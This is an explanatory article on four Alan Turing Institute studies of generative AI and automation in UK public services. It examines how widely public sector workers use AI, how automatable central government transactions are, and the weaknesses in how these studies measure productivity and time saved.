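# Helen Margetts, Jonathan Bright and colleagues on generative AI in the UK public sector

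## The studies, their authors and what they set out to measure

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text or images in response to a prompt. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published four studies of what generative and other AI might do for public services. The first, published in January 2024, surveyed people working in the NHS, schools and other British services. The second, two months later, estimated how much of central government's paperwork could be automated. The third, in 2025, examined how public sector workers spend their time, and the fourth, in November 2026, was another survey, covering ten countries. All four relate to the hope that AI can give public servants back some of the hours they spend on administration.

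### The programme and the four works

The work came out of the institute's Public Policy Programme, directed by Helen Margetts, a political scientist who began as a computer programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox. According to her Oxford Internet Institute staff page, *Professor Helen Margetts*, she has been Professor of Society and the Internet at Oxford since 2004 and directed the Turing programme from 2018 to 2025, so she held both posts when the 2024 papers appeared. She also founded the programme, according to *Professor Helen Margetts OBE FBA*, her profile at the London School of Economics, where she is now a visiting professor. The programme worked with more than 100 policy-making organisations. Margetts states on the Oxford page that it took only public money, most of it from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Jonathan Bright was a researcher in the programme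 and led the first survey. By the time of the second, he had moved to another UK organisation, pattrn.ai.

Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) ran that first survey, reported in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*, to find out how many public sector workers used generative AI, what they used it for, and what they thought it did or could do for their productivity. They wanted to fill a gap, since others had counted ChatGPT users among company employees, British adults and Canadian federal officials, but hardly anyone had asked staff in classrooms and hospital wards. In November 2023 they surveyed 938 people in the NHS, schools, universities, social care and the emergency services. They released the paper on 3 January 2024 and published a journal version in 2025.

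*AI for bureaucratic productivity*, published by Straub, Hashem and colleagues in March 2024, covers only central government, which leaves out the NHS, the police and local councils. They define a transaction as one exchange of information, money or permission between a government body and a member of the public or a business. Political scientists had long studied how bureaucracies behave, and economists how much they cost, but in their view nobody had counted the individual transactions across a whole government or asked how many consist of repetitive, rule-following work. Their main count, 143 million transactions a year, covers the services in which an official has to make a decision, such as issuing a passport. The paper deals less with generative AI than the other three do. Its main measure concerns automation in general, and the researchers considered generative AI in a further exercise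 on 20 services that had scored low on routine work.

The Turing team carried out the working-time study for an official review. In June 2023 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, to review how the government measures the productivity of public services. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), the review commissioned a survey in which public sector workers kept a diary of a single day, and the team then judged which of the recorded activities generative AI might shorten. Hashem, Bright and colleagues (2025) published the result in *Mapping the Potential*, which is best known for the figure of 41% of working time.

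Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) report the second survey in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* They questioned 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. They asked again about use, and added questions on whether employers had adopted AI, whether the technology had raised employers' expectations of staff, and whether workers knew of the official guidance. The answers date from March 2025, twenty months before publication, so even the newest of the four works describes people using the tools of early 2025.

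Margetts co-wrote only the transactions paper, where she is listed last of eight authors. The findings of the two surveys and the working-time study are her colleagues', although the first survey also came from the programme she directed. Bright, Youmna Hashem and Saba Esnaashari co-wrote all four studies.

### The productivity problem

Both surveys start from the statistic that the productivity of UK public services grew by an average of 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, or about 4.5% in total. Governments ran a succession of digital programmes in those years. Bright and colleagues conclude that the public sector had taken little advantage of two decades of digital technology, or at least had not turned it into higher productivity.

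The 0.2% figure comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which published it on 17 November in *Public service productivity, UK* (2023) and labelled it experimental. The average for 1997 to 2019 was still 0.2% after the ONS overhauled its methods in March 2025, but productivity growth varied widely between services and years. Healthcare productivity grew by 0.9% a year, while productivity in public order and safety, which covers courts, prisons and fire services, fell by 1.4% a year in the original estimate. Total productivity fell gradually until 2010, when budgets were growing quickly, and then rose steadily until 2019. Later releases put growth in the decade before the pandemic at between 0.7% and 0.9% a year. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of technology from the effect of spending, so the 0.2% alone is a poor measure of digital government. It does show that whatever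 computers contributed was too small, or too obscured by other factors, to raise the total much.

The ONS calculates public service productivity by dividing the volume of services delivered, adjusted for quality where possible, by all the inputs used to deliver them. In March 2026 it explained that these inputs include purchased goods and services and the wear on buildings and equipment, as well as staff. For more than a third of public services, the ONS has no direct measure of output and assumes that output equals inputs, which fixes productivity growth at zero. Immigration and citizenship is one of these areas, so a tool that halved the time officials spend on an immigration application would not change the official productivity figure for that service.

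Productivity fell sharply in the pandemic. In November 2026 the ONS provisionally estimated that it grew 0.5% in 2025 but was still 2.9% below its 2019 level.

### Margetts on digital government

Margetts had been writing about the disappointments of government computing long before ChatGPT. *Digital Era Governance* (2006), which she wrote with Patrick Dunleavy, Simon Bastow and Jane Tinkler, compares government IT in seven countries and attributes much of the disappointment to contracts. Governments that gave a few very large suppliers long contracts to run their systems, with the UK a leading example, tended to get poor results and to lose the in-house expertise they needed to manage those suppliers. The book also argues against New Public Management, the reform movement of the 1980s and 1990s that broke departments up into agencies and brought in competition and private-sector incentives.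 Margetts and her co-authors thought digital technology called instead for joining services up again, organising them around citizens' needs, and treating the digital version of a service as the service itself. Esnaashari and colleagues cite the book when they write that old systems, regulation and organisational inertia have held public bodies back.

Her later essays are about AI. In "Rethink government with AI" (2019), Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu urged governments to use it to tailor services to individuals, make better forecasts and simulate complex systems before changing policy. "Rethinking AI for Good Governance" (2022), which she wrote alone, covers detection, prediction and data-driven decision-making. She argues that government decisions carry more moral weight than firms' decisions because they allocate resources and protect rights, and that the state should therefore build its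 own capacity and develop AI with a public ethos.

Both essays came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They treat AI as something a government builds for a particular purpose, using specialists and data. The AI that public service workers started using in 2023 did not come from projects of this kind.

### A tool that needs no procurement

Bright and colleagues describe most earlier digital projects in government as ones in which a central body conceives, buys and installs the system. A hospital that wants software to help triage emergency patients, for example, has to define the problem, find the money, run a tender and install the result. A worker with an internet connection can use generative AI without such a project, because the basic versions are free or come bundled with office software the employer already has. A teacher can try one on a Sunday evening without telling anyone.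 This is bottom-up adoption, in which workers choose to take up a tool that their employer has not bought or introduced.

Bright and colleagues borrow the term "street-level bureaucrats" from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky to explain why this might matter. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky used it for teachers, police officers, social workers and other front-line staff who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion over how they do it. He argued that the routines they develop to cope with too many cases become, in practice, the policy that citizens experience. If he is right, a tool that changes how a social worker writes up a visit can change the service itself without any decision by a minister or manager. Bright and colleagues also suspect that staff will welcome a tool they choose themselves more than an imposed one, because they value their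 discretion and can fit the tool to their own needs. The term suits the sample only loosely, because the researchers did not ask what job each person did, and someone who works in a school may be in its HR office.

The same freedom has drawbacks. Colleagues may use the tool in quite different ways, which is hard to reconcile with a public body's duty to treat people equally. Esnaashari and colleagues add that a worker who picks the tool alone also has to judge its risks alone, and is probably using a consumer product on consumer terms, where worries about private data are most pressing. This kind of use is also harder for researchers to track, because no purchase order records it and the simplest way to find out about it is to ask people.

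### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the public discussion of these studies is about time saved. None of the four measured it, though each reports something that sounds similar. Suppose all four applied their methods to a teacher who spends an hour planning a science lesson.

| Quantity | What it records about the lesson plan | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a tool | She says that she uses ChatGPT in her work | Bright and colleagues; Esnaashari and colleagues |
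| Expected saving | She thinks AI could take a third off the time | Bright and colleagues |
| Automatability | Two of the five tasks in planning follow fixed rules, so the score is 40% | Straub and colleagues |
| Exposure | A rater judges that generative AI could do a lot to shorten "lesson planning" | Hashem and colleagues |
| Measured time saving | Someone times the planning with and without the tool, checking and correcting included | None of the four |

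Suppose a teacher spends five minutes explaining what she wants, and the tool drafts her plan in a minute. She then spends twenty-five minutes checking the draft against the syllabus and finds an experiment that her school has no equipment for. Rewriting takes another half hour, which brings the total to sixty-one minutes. She has saved no time, although she used the tool and expected to save a third of her time, and the scores for automatability and exposure have not changed.

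None of the four is a measurement of time saved. Use is recorded as yes or no, and people keep using tools for reasons other than speed; someone may prefer the worksheets AI produces, for example. Expected saving is an opinion, and in the first survey Bright and colleagues asked for it from people who had never used the technology as well as from users. Those who thought AI could cut their administrative work moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show by how much. In the second survey, users said whether AI had made them more productive. That is a judgement about something that has already happened, but nobody timed the work.

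Automatability is measured by counting tasks, regardless of how long each one takes. If the teacher's two rule-bound tasks are copying the date and filing the plan, a score of 40% may represent two minutes of her hour. The school's software may also file the plan already, and Straub and colleagues note that they have no measure of how much of the work in their services is now automated. They estimate the total working time saved by assuming a saving of one minute per transaction. Exposure comes closest to measuring time, because the rater considers whether generative AI could shorten the activity. But the rater is still judging a description of the work, and it only becomes clear in use how much correction a particular draft needs and whether the teacher has the tool.

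The scores can also understate how much time AI could save. A teacher whose planning is creative work with no routine tasks would score zero for automatability, but the tool might still save her twenty minutes by giving her a good idea at the start.

To find the fifth quantity, a researcher has to compare the same work, done to the same standard, with and without the tool. Assigning the tool at random helps, because teachers who took it up early may already have been quick planners. Even then, saving ten minutes per lesson does not by itself raise productivity as the ONS defines it. That depends on whether teachers spend the time on their pupils, do more paperwork or go home earlier.

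## How many public service workers use generative AI and what they expect of it

### The survey of November 2023

Bright and colleagues recruited their 938 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They paid respondents the equivalent of about £20 an hour and threw out the answers of anyone who failed an attention check. Two thirds of the sample were women, and the average respondent had spent about eleven years in their profession.

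Of those surveyed, 209 people, or 22%, said they used generative AI in their work. The share was 36% in universities and just over 30% in schools, but only 17% in the NHS, 12% in the emergency services and 11% in social care. Men were about 50% more likely to use it than women, and people under 30 about three times as likely as people over 60. Almost 60% of users used it daily or weekly, mostly ChatGPT, for tasks such as drafting emails, preparing lesson materials and writing reports. A year after ChatGPT's release, generative AI was already more widely used than two older kinds of AI that the researchers asked about, except in the emergency services. Overall, 10% of respondents used systems that support decisions, such as hospital triage software, and 9% used systems that process images or sound, such as facial recognition.

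Twice as many people, 45%, knew of generative AI being used in their area of work. That figure includes the users themselves, because the researchers asked people about their own use only if they had first said they knew of such systems around them. So about 23% of the sample knew of the technology but did not use it. The survey may have missed a few users because of the order of the questions. For example, a nurse who wrote up notes with ChatGPT and believed she was the only one doing so could have answered no to the awareness question, and would then not have been asked about her own use.

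Bright and colleagues warn that their sample probably does not represent the public sector, since people who fill in online surveys for money are likely to differ from other public sector workers. Henseke, Davies and colleagues provide a rough check in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, which uses a random-sample survey of 4,893 British workers from between late 2023 and mid-2024. They found that 15% of those in health, education and public administration used AI software. The nearest figure from Bright and colleagues' Prolific sample is 33%, for AI of any kind.

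Some of that gap comes from wording. Henseke and colleagues asked whether a person's job involved using software with AI and did not define the term, so a teacher who occasionally tried ChatGPT might have said no. They found that about one worker in five used AI across all industries. In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work*, another random-sample survey from early 2024, 36% of people said they had used AI in their work. A closer match for the NHS is *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems*, which covers 929 doctors questioned in December 2023 and January 2024, of whom 16% used generative AI. However, that survey also came from the Turing Institute, as the General Medical Council notes in *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, and doctors are only one part of the NHS workforce. The 22% figure may be too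 high, though probably not wildly so.

### Who answered which questions

Several of the best-known results from 2023 describe only the people who already used AI.

| Result | Who got the question |
|---|---|
| 45% knew of generative AI in use in their area of work | All 938 respondents |
| 61% trusted the output of the generative AI they used | The 209 generative AI users |
| 32% said their workplace had clear guidance on it | The 209 generative AI users |
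| Over 80% in social care said AI enhanced their productivity | Users of at least one of the three kinds of AI |
| 16% worried that AI would eventually replace their job | All 938 respondents |
| 76% thought the UK was missing chances to improve services with AI | All 938 respondents |

The 61% therefore comes to about 127 people, or 14% of the sample. People who distrust a tool tend not to use it, so high trust among users is unsurprising. It is perhaps more interesting that four in ten users did not say they trusted the output but still used the tool.

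In their abstract, Bright and colleagues say that 32% of "respondents" felt they had clear guidance from their employer, which suggests the whole sample, but the figure is about 67 of the 209 users. The other 729 people were not asked, and their answers are hard to guess because guidance affects who becomes a user. If a hospital banned ChatGPT, for example, its staff would have clear guidance, but most of them would not have been asked about it. The result does support the narrower concern that most users did not think their employer had told them clearly how to use these tools.

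The social care result comes from very few people. Only about 18 of the 160 social care respondents used generative AI. The result also includes any who used one of the other two kinds of AI, and anyone who used several kinds answered about the one they used most.

The figures on fear of replacement are more reliable because every respondent answered the question. The fear was most common in universities, at 25%, and did not differ significantly between users and non-users.

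### A day a week for the NHS

NHS workers in the sample said they spent almost 50% of their time on bureaucracy, and by Bright and colleagues' calculation they thought AI could bring this below 30%. The researchers describe this difference of about 20 percentage points as a day a week. To save that much, AI would have to remove about 40% of the time NHS staff spend on administration.

The estimate came from three questions. All respondents first used a slider from 0 to 100 to show what percentage of their working week they spent on bureaucracy and administration. They then answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether AI could reduce that time. Only those who answered "yes" used a second slider to show what percentage of their administrative time AI could help reduce.

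Respondents could not answer that AI would add to their administrative work, for example because they would have to check its drafts or document how they had used it. Those who expected this could only say no, so the average could include expected savings of any size but no expected increases.

Bright and colleagues do not explain in the preprint how they treated people who answered "no" or "not sure" when calculating the average. Some people must have given those answers, because the researchers report that generative AI users were more likely than others to say that AI could cut the time. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 NHS workers each spend half their week on administration. Sixty say that AI could reduce that time, by 40% on average, and the other forty say no or are not sure.

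- If the average covers only the sixty, administration falls from 50% of the week to 30%, which is the reported day.
- If the other forty count as expecting no change, the average reduction is 24%. Administration falls to 38% of the week, and the saving is three fifths of a day.

The published figure may instead already count the doubters as zero. If it does, and the same 60% said yes, they must have expected AI to remove two thirds of their administration on average. That would be a remarkable forecast, since only about 39 of the 228 NHS respondents had used the technology.

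The wording is also ambiguous. A doctor who marked 40% may have meant that AI could eliminate 40% of her paperwork, or that it could help somewhat with 40% of it, which would be a much smaller saving. The question was also about AI in general, whereas the abstract presents the answer as the effect of generative AI "properly exploited".

People who used generative AI expected it to save about two more hours a week than non-users did. Bright and colleagues take this as a sign that users can see a real benefit. An equally plausible explanation is that people who expected a lot from the technology were the first to try it.

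The 50% starting point is also an estimate, and it depends on what people count as bureaucracy. In February 2024 the Office for National Statistics had 1,915 public sector workers keep online diaries of their working days. Those whose main activity included managing patients spent more than six hours a day on it. That is more time than the 50% estimate would seem to allow, but the average leaves out everyone who did no patient care that day, including many NHS office staff, so neither figure disproves the other. In interviews that accompanied the diaries, staff generally regarded most of their administration as essential. A maternity worker explained that her team relied on its records in litigation: "If it's not documented, it didn't happen." Some of what the NHS respondents called bureaucracy is probably of this kind, and AI can at most help staff write it faster. Staff also complained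 of entering the same information into several unconnected computer systems, a problem that a chatbot does little to fix.

The figure of a day a week is best treated as a measure of how much time NHS staff hoped to save in late 2023. Civil servants who were asked later how much time they believed AI was already saving them gave more modest answers. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that 27% thought it saved them at least an hour a week.

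### From 22% to 55%

Esnaashari and colleagues ran the second survey in March 2025, again using Prolific. Of the 999 British respondents, 55% reported using generative AI, compared with 65% in the seven EU countries, 70% in the United States and 84% in South Africa. Esnaashari and colleagues present the British result as a rise from 22% in sixteen months.

The two British samples differ in several ways that could exaggerate the rise, but the wider range of occupations in 2025 explains none of it. The 2025 survey was open to the whole public sector, including IT specialists and finance officials, who might be expected to use AI more than nurses or social workers do. Esnaashari and colleagues break down British use by profession only for AI of any kind. On that measure, use was 70% in education, 59% in public safety, 58% in healthcare and 54% in social welfare and housing. Weighting those four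 groups by their shares of the 2023 sample gives about 63%, compared with 61% for all British respondents in 2025. Age doesn't explain the rise either, because the share of British respondents under 30 fell from 19% to 12%.

Past users affect the comparison more. Bright and colleagues asked in the present tense whether people use generative AI, while the 2025 figures appear to include people who had used it and stopped. Across the ten countries, 74% had used some form of AI at work, with 63% still using it and 11% having stopped. If British users of generative AI had stopped at the same rate, current use in the UK would be about 47% (55 × 63/74), still more than double the 2023 figure. This correction may be slightly too large, because the 2023 users included some who had tried the technology only once or twice.

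So use of generative AI among British public sector workers on Prolific seems to have more than doubled. It is less clear that use reached 55%, or even 47%, across the whole public sector. Esnaashari and colleagues say that people on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology, that they did not weight the answers to match the public sector workforce, and that the sample does not represent it. Using the same platform twice removes some of this bias from the comparison, but only if people on Prolific took up AI no faster than other public sector workers.

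Other surveys found lower use. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 32% of workers across the economy used AI in their jobs and another 6% had stopped using it. In education, 41% used it, far below the 70% of British education staff in the Prolific sample. Growth looks slower among family doctors, at least in their clinical work, where Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a rise from 20% to 25% in a year.

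The GP figure, however, covers only use in clinical practice, so it leaves out a doctor who asks ChatGPT to polish an email to a supplier. In the 2025 survey, more than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read, review or edit documents. Working directly with the public was among the least common uses. Of the workers who told YouGov they used AI, 60% said they used it for "very little" of their job, so a high rate of use does not mean that much of the work is done with AI.

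### Employers and official guidance

Only 36% of the British respondents in 2025 said that their organisation had adopted AI. Since 55% had used generative AI, at least 19% of the sample must have used it in organisations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. The true share is probably higher, because not everyone in an adopting organisation uses the tools. The gap was especially wide in education, where 70% used some form of AI and 27% said their employer had adopted it. These figures fit the account of bottom-up adoption. So does the survey of 1,005 GPs in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, in which 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use these tools, 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had received no professional training in them.

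Esnaashari and colleagues also asked workers whether they had heard of particular official documents. Only 8% of British respondents said they knew of the UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024), which had come out fourteen months before the survey. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that the problem is less a lack of policy than that policy isn't reaching staff.

The 8% is weak evidence for that conclusion. The government wrote the framework for civil servants and people working in government organisations, but more than half of the British sample worked in education or healthcare. A primary school teacher has little reason to know about it. The UK government (2025) had also replaced the framework with the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* on 10 February, before the survey. And 9% of the American respondents said they knew of the British framework, slightly more than the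 British did. It is hard to believe that so many Americans had really come across it. Some people evidently tick a title that sounds familiar or, as Esnaashari and colleagues suggest, one they feel they ought to know. True awareness in Britain may have been well below 8%.

Better evidence of the problem comes from a plainer question asked in 2025, when 65% of the British respondents, users and non-users together, were concerned about a lack of guidance on how to use AI systems. This can't show whether things had improved since 2023, because Bright and colleagues asked only users then, and asked them about their own workplace. But it suggests that many workers still wanted more help than they were getting, despite what the government had published.

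### Whether employers now expect more

About 80% of users in the 2025 survey said generative AI had made them more productive, 67% said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work, and 29% said it had increased what was expected of them.

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Esnaashari and colleagues write that "only" 29% report higher expectations, and they wonder whether the technology has changed very much. But in the discussion they treat the same figure, nearly a third, as a warning. Bright and colleagues had suggested that saving a day a week might support a four-day working week, while Esnaashari and colleagues raise the possibility that higher demands will absorb the saved time instead.

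The average combines very different results from different countries. More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, but fewer than 20% did in the UK, the EU countries and the United States. South Africans made up about three in ten of the users but, on these figures, more than half of those who reported higher expectations. The South African sample was also younger and had more supervisors and technology workers. Across all the countries, nearly half of the users in technology jobs reported higher expectations. For Britain, the survey gives little sign that employers were using up the gains by raising expectations by March 2025.

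That could change. An employer who doesn't know that a social worker drafts her reports with ChatGPT has no reason to ask her for more of them. In South Africa, where expectations had risen most, about half of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI. But the samples differ in many other ways, so the link between adoption and expectations is only a guess. The survey also can't show where any saved time went. Esnaashari and colleagues asked separate questions about productivity, enjoyable work and expectations, all at one point in time. A worker could agree with all three statements if her manager wanted more from her and she still finished earlier. To find out whether new demands had taken up the saved time, researchers would have to follow the same people as they started using the tools and record their hours and workload.

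## How many government transactions could be automated

Both surveys depend on what workers said about their own jobs, whereas the transactions paper draws on public records and web pages. Straub and colleagues used the records to count how often people and businesses deal with central government, and the web pages to judge how much of the work behind each service follows fixed rules. Their best-known result is that 84% of 143 million transactions a year are highly automatable.

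### Counting the transactions

The government publishes no official list of its services, so Straub and colleagues used one that civil servants working on digital services maintain themselves. It gave them 377 services from 57 organisations.

Finding out how often people use each service was harder. The government published figures on its Performance Platform website until 2017, and the team behind the site also gave the researchers records going back to 2012. The researchers found transaction volumes for 118 services using these sources and a few numbers from web searches. Many of the others had no match because they were new, such as those dealing with Covid-19 or Brexit, or because the government had restructured them, as it did with benefits when it introduced Universal Credit. For the remaining 259, the researchers used a regression model to estimate volumes from each service's type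 and the number of visits to its web page. The model has an R² of 0.81, which means it explains about four fifths of the variation in transaction volumes.

The total is about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of them are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, partly because number-plate cameras and car insurers make these checks often. The median service handles about 44,000 transactions.

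Straub and colleagues point out that the model estimated only 99 million of the 965 million transactions, so its errors have little effect on the total. But the model's share is small mainly because there are so many vehicle tax checks. Without them, its share is more than a quarter. Most of the recorded volumes also date from 2017 or earlier.

The researchers reviewed all 377 services and classed 201 as decision-based. These account for 143 million transactions, or about 15% of the total. The researchers excluded services that only provide information, which they regard as already automated. They also excluded services they knew too little about and those that require a special government account. Some of the services that require an account may well involve decisions too, so the 143 million figure is probably too low.

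The 143 million "complex repetitive transactions" in the abstract were not necessarily very complex. A service qualified if someone in government had to make a decision, usually one that changes an official record. PublicTechnology's *More than four in five government transactions ripe for automation* (2024) gives registering to vote and applying for a National Insurance number as examples.

### The automatability index

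The method comes from labour economics. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers are best at tasks that people can write down as explicit rules. Economists have since used the share of these routine tasks in an occupation to estimate how easily computers could do the work. Straub and colleagues applied the idea to services, which let them assess the work of issuing a passport without predicting what would happen to passport officers.

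At least one researcher read each service's web page and guidance and followed the application process. The researchers then inferred what officials must do from what the applicant had to do. If an applicant has to provide proof of address, someone presumably has to check it. They chose matching tasks from a list of 193 in the International Standard Classification of Occupations and classed each as routine or non-routine, following earlier economic research. The average service had about seven tasks.

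The index is the number of routine tasks minus the number of non-routine tasks, divided by the number of all tasks. It runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Take a service with eight tasks, six of them routine:

- The original index is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.
- The rescaled index is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

The rescaled index equals the share of tasks that are routine, in this case six out of eight. A service counts as highly automatable if it scores at least 0.75, a threshold the researchers took from earlier studies.

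With so few tasks per service, a single judgement can decide the result. If the reviewer had chosen a non-routine task in place of one of the six routine ones, the score would have been 0.63 and the service would have failed.

Of the 201 services, 149 (74%) reached the threshold. They are busier than average, so they account for 84% of the transactions. PublicTechnology confused the two measures and reported that 84% of the services could be easily automated. All 20 services from the two agencies that deal with drivers and vehicles reached the threshold. Services to do with benefits, childcare and national security tended to score lowest. The least routine service was appealing against a visa or immigration decision, where about 38% of the tasks were routine.

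The 84% is a share of transactions, not of the work they involve. In the example above, all of the service's transactions count towards the 84%, even though two of the eight tasks still need a person every time.

At the other extreme, 66 services scored 1, meaning the researchers found no non-routine tasks in them. This is strange, because they had selected these services for requiring an official to make a decision. The score makes sense if the decisions follow fixed rules, such as a minimum age for driving. But an ordinary computer program can apply such rules, and in some of these services one may already do so.

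### One minute per transaction

Straub and colleagues illustrate the size of the opportunity by supposing that automation saves one minute on each highly automatable transaction. The calculation goes as follows:

- 84% of 143 million is about 120 million transactions.
- One minute for each comes to about 2 million hours.
- A full-time employee works 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,693 hours a year.
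- Dividing 2 million by 1,693 gives about 1,200 person-years.

In the abstract they describe this as the result of saving a minute "per complex transaction", which suggests a minute on all 143 million, or about 1,400 person-years. Jonathan Bright made the figure sound smaller still when he told reporters that a minute per transaction would save "hundreds of thousands of hours" a year (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*).

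These slips matter much less than the assumption of one minute saved per transaction. If the true saving were ten minutes, the total would be about 12,000 person-years. If software already handles a transaction without an official, there is no staff time to save.

The central government workforce is about 500,000, so 1,200 person-years is about 0.24% of its time. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) values that time at about £29 million a year, using an administrative assistant's salary of £24,000. This is less than 0.1% of the £45 billion a year that the government hopes to gain from digitisation, although Connected by Data adds that a worthwhile AI system would presumably save much more than a minute. Otto and Donaghy (2026) repeat the one-minute figure and the 84% in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a Fabian Society report on AI in the civil service, as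 evidence that AI could help make government more efficient.

### Generative AI and the less routine services

The 84% figure measures how routine the work is, not what generative AI can do. Fixed rules determine whether someone has paid enough contributions to qualify for a benefit, so a conventional program can check this cheaply and give the same answer every time, and a chatbot adds little. A chatbot may be more useful for summarising a long personal statement, but that task is hard to reduce to rules and so would lower a service's score.

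Straub and colleagues recognised this and separately rated the potential for generative AI in 20 of the less routine services as none, low, medium or high. All 20 scored below 0.75 and were priorities for the government. The researchers considered whether generative AI could help officials manage cases, answer the public and keep records, as well as how staff organise the work and what tools they use.

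| Potential | Number of services | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Registering a landlord's exemption from energy efficiency standards |
| Medium | 14 | Legal aid, pension credit, skilled worker visas |
| Low | 5 | Standard visitor visas, national security vetting |

They conclude that generative AI makes the potential for automation even higher than the share of routine tasks suggests. The ratings only modestly support this. They cover 20 of the 52 services below the threshold, and "medium potential" does not correspond to any number of minutes or share of tasks. The scale also doesn't distinguish between helping an official and doing the official's work, so a medium rating doesn't necessarily mean that any of the work could be automated.

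The researchers did not rate the 149 highly automatable services in this way, so they have no estimate of how many of the 120 million transactions generative AI could handle. Readers of the press coverage could easily have missed this. Computer Weekly reported the 84% figure, which is not a finding about generative AI, under the headline "Generative AI is going to change the face of government".

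### Is routine work automatable?

Straub and colleagues state that they assume routine tasks are the easiest to automate. The government later made a similar assumption when it estimated that AI could do 62% of administrative assistants' work (Government Transformation, *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*). In a note on the method, quoted in Verdict, the science department acknowledged that it "does not assess the current feasibility of automating them".

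One weakness is that the researchers inferred the tasks from public web pages. A web page shows what an applicant has to send in, but not what happens when the documents don't match and an official has to phone the applicant to find out why. This work is probably less routine than the rest, so leaving it out would make a service look easier to automate than it is. Straub and colleagues accept that they cannot be sure they matched tasks to services correctly, and they call for a more detailed mapping inside government, with help from the staff who deliver the services.

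A team from the Government Digital Service and the University of Exeter has since done part of this. In *Beyond Automation* (2025, since expanded), Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from civil service job adverts and had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. For the average role, the estimate was about 36%. This doesn't contradict the 84%, because that figure is a share of transactions in services that pass a threshold, while the adverts also cover prison officers and policy advisers. Job adverts are also biased, because they tend to leave out routine administration.

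They checked the scores by asking fifteen experts in AI tools for the civil service to rate the same 71 tasks. The experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language models disagreed most about junior clerical tasks. About half scored these tasks near zero and the rest scored them highly, mainly because they differed on whether the work needed a person to be physically involved. The transactions paper treats clerical tasks as the easiest to automate. Straub and colleagues had a simpler job, since they only had to choose tasks from a fixed list, but classing a task as routine does not show whether a machine can do it.

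Some of the work may also be automated already, which the researchers did not measure. Storing completed documents on a computer and maintaining a computer filing system were among the tasks they assigned most often, each to more than 100 services. An online form can do much of this as soon as the applicant submits it. If two of the six routine tasks in the earlier example are already automated, officials are left with six tasks, four of them routine, and the score for their remaining work falls from 0.75 to 0.67, below the threshold.

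There is good evidence that automation was under way well before 2024. According to the Institute for Government's *Technology and the future of the government workforce*, HMRC, the tax authority, had 78 robotic processes by 2019, handling more than 15.7 million transactions that would once have needed a person. Connected by Data suspects that the easiest opportunities have gone, and notes that the number of junior administrative staff fell by 63% at the Department for Work and Pensions and by 59% at HMRC between 2010 and 2024. Those falls are weaker evidence of automation, since budget cuts could also explain them.

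The score also counts tasks without weighting them by how long each one takes, so routine work may take up much less than three quarters of the time in a service that scores 0.75.

Mistakes could also use up some of the savings. Suppose software saves a minute on each of 100 transactions but gets two of them wrong. If each mistake takes an official 50 minutes to correct, the software saves no time overall. Bright told Futurescot that nobody has a good understanding of how often government processes fail now, and that anyone bringing in AI should compare its error rate with the existing one. That is a fair test, but it needs data that the transactions paper does not contain.

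Finally, services change quickly. The researchers found more retired services (457) in their data than operating ones (377). They therefore recommend automating general procedures, such as identity checks, that a department can reuse when a particular service disappears.

### The transactions left out

Straub and colleagues argue that their total is, if anything, too low. They counted only transactions that start a service. For example, they included about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. They also left out local government and the NHS. They are confident that a full count across government would reach at least tens of billions.

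They are surely right that the full number is larger, but they infer its size from the almost one billion transactions already in their data, most of which are vehicle tax checks that take up little or no staff time. The 84% also may not hold across the larger total. Existing benefit claims, for instance, belong to one of the topics that scored lowest for automatability.

### Jobs and the unions

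The researchers write that very few occupations "can or should be entirely replaced by technology, especially in public services". They hope automation will give officials more time for work that needs judgement.

Ministers had been less cautious. In February 2024, a month before the paper came out, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden called AI the "only sustainable path" to a smaller civil service. The civil service union PCS understood him to want to cut 66,000 posts. To free up that many people's working time, AI would have to save about 56 minutes on each of the 120 million transactions. When the paper appeared, a government spokesperson welcomed it and told PublicTechnology that the government had never seen AI as a tool simply to replace jobs.

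Jon Richards of Unison, a public service union, gave a guarded welcome in Computer Weekly. He thought AI could free staff to work with the public if it made repetitive tasks more efficient, but he warned employers against using it to save money through redundancies. PCS took a similar view of AI in general that month. Its general secretary, Fran Heathcote, told the Morning Star that the union wanted AI to do basic processing so that staff could tackle work currently left undone. PCS also wanted an agreement to prohibit systems that take people out of decisions. Such a ban would limit automation in the services the researchers scored, which they had chosen because those services involved a decision.

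Otto and Donaghy surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for senior public servants that supported their research, in August and September 2025. Only 29% said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, and 66% wanted more say in how their department adopted it.

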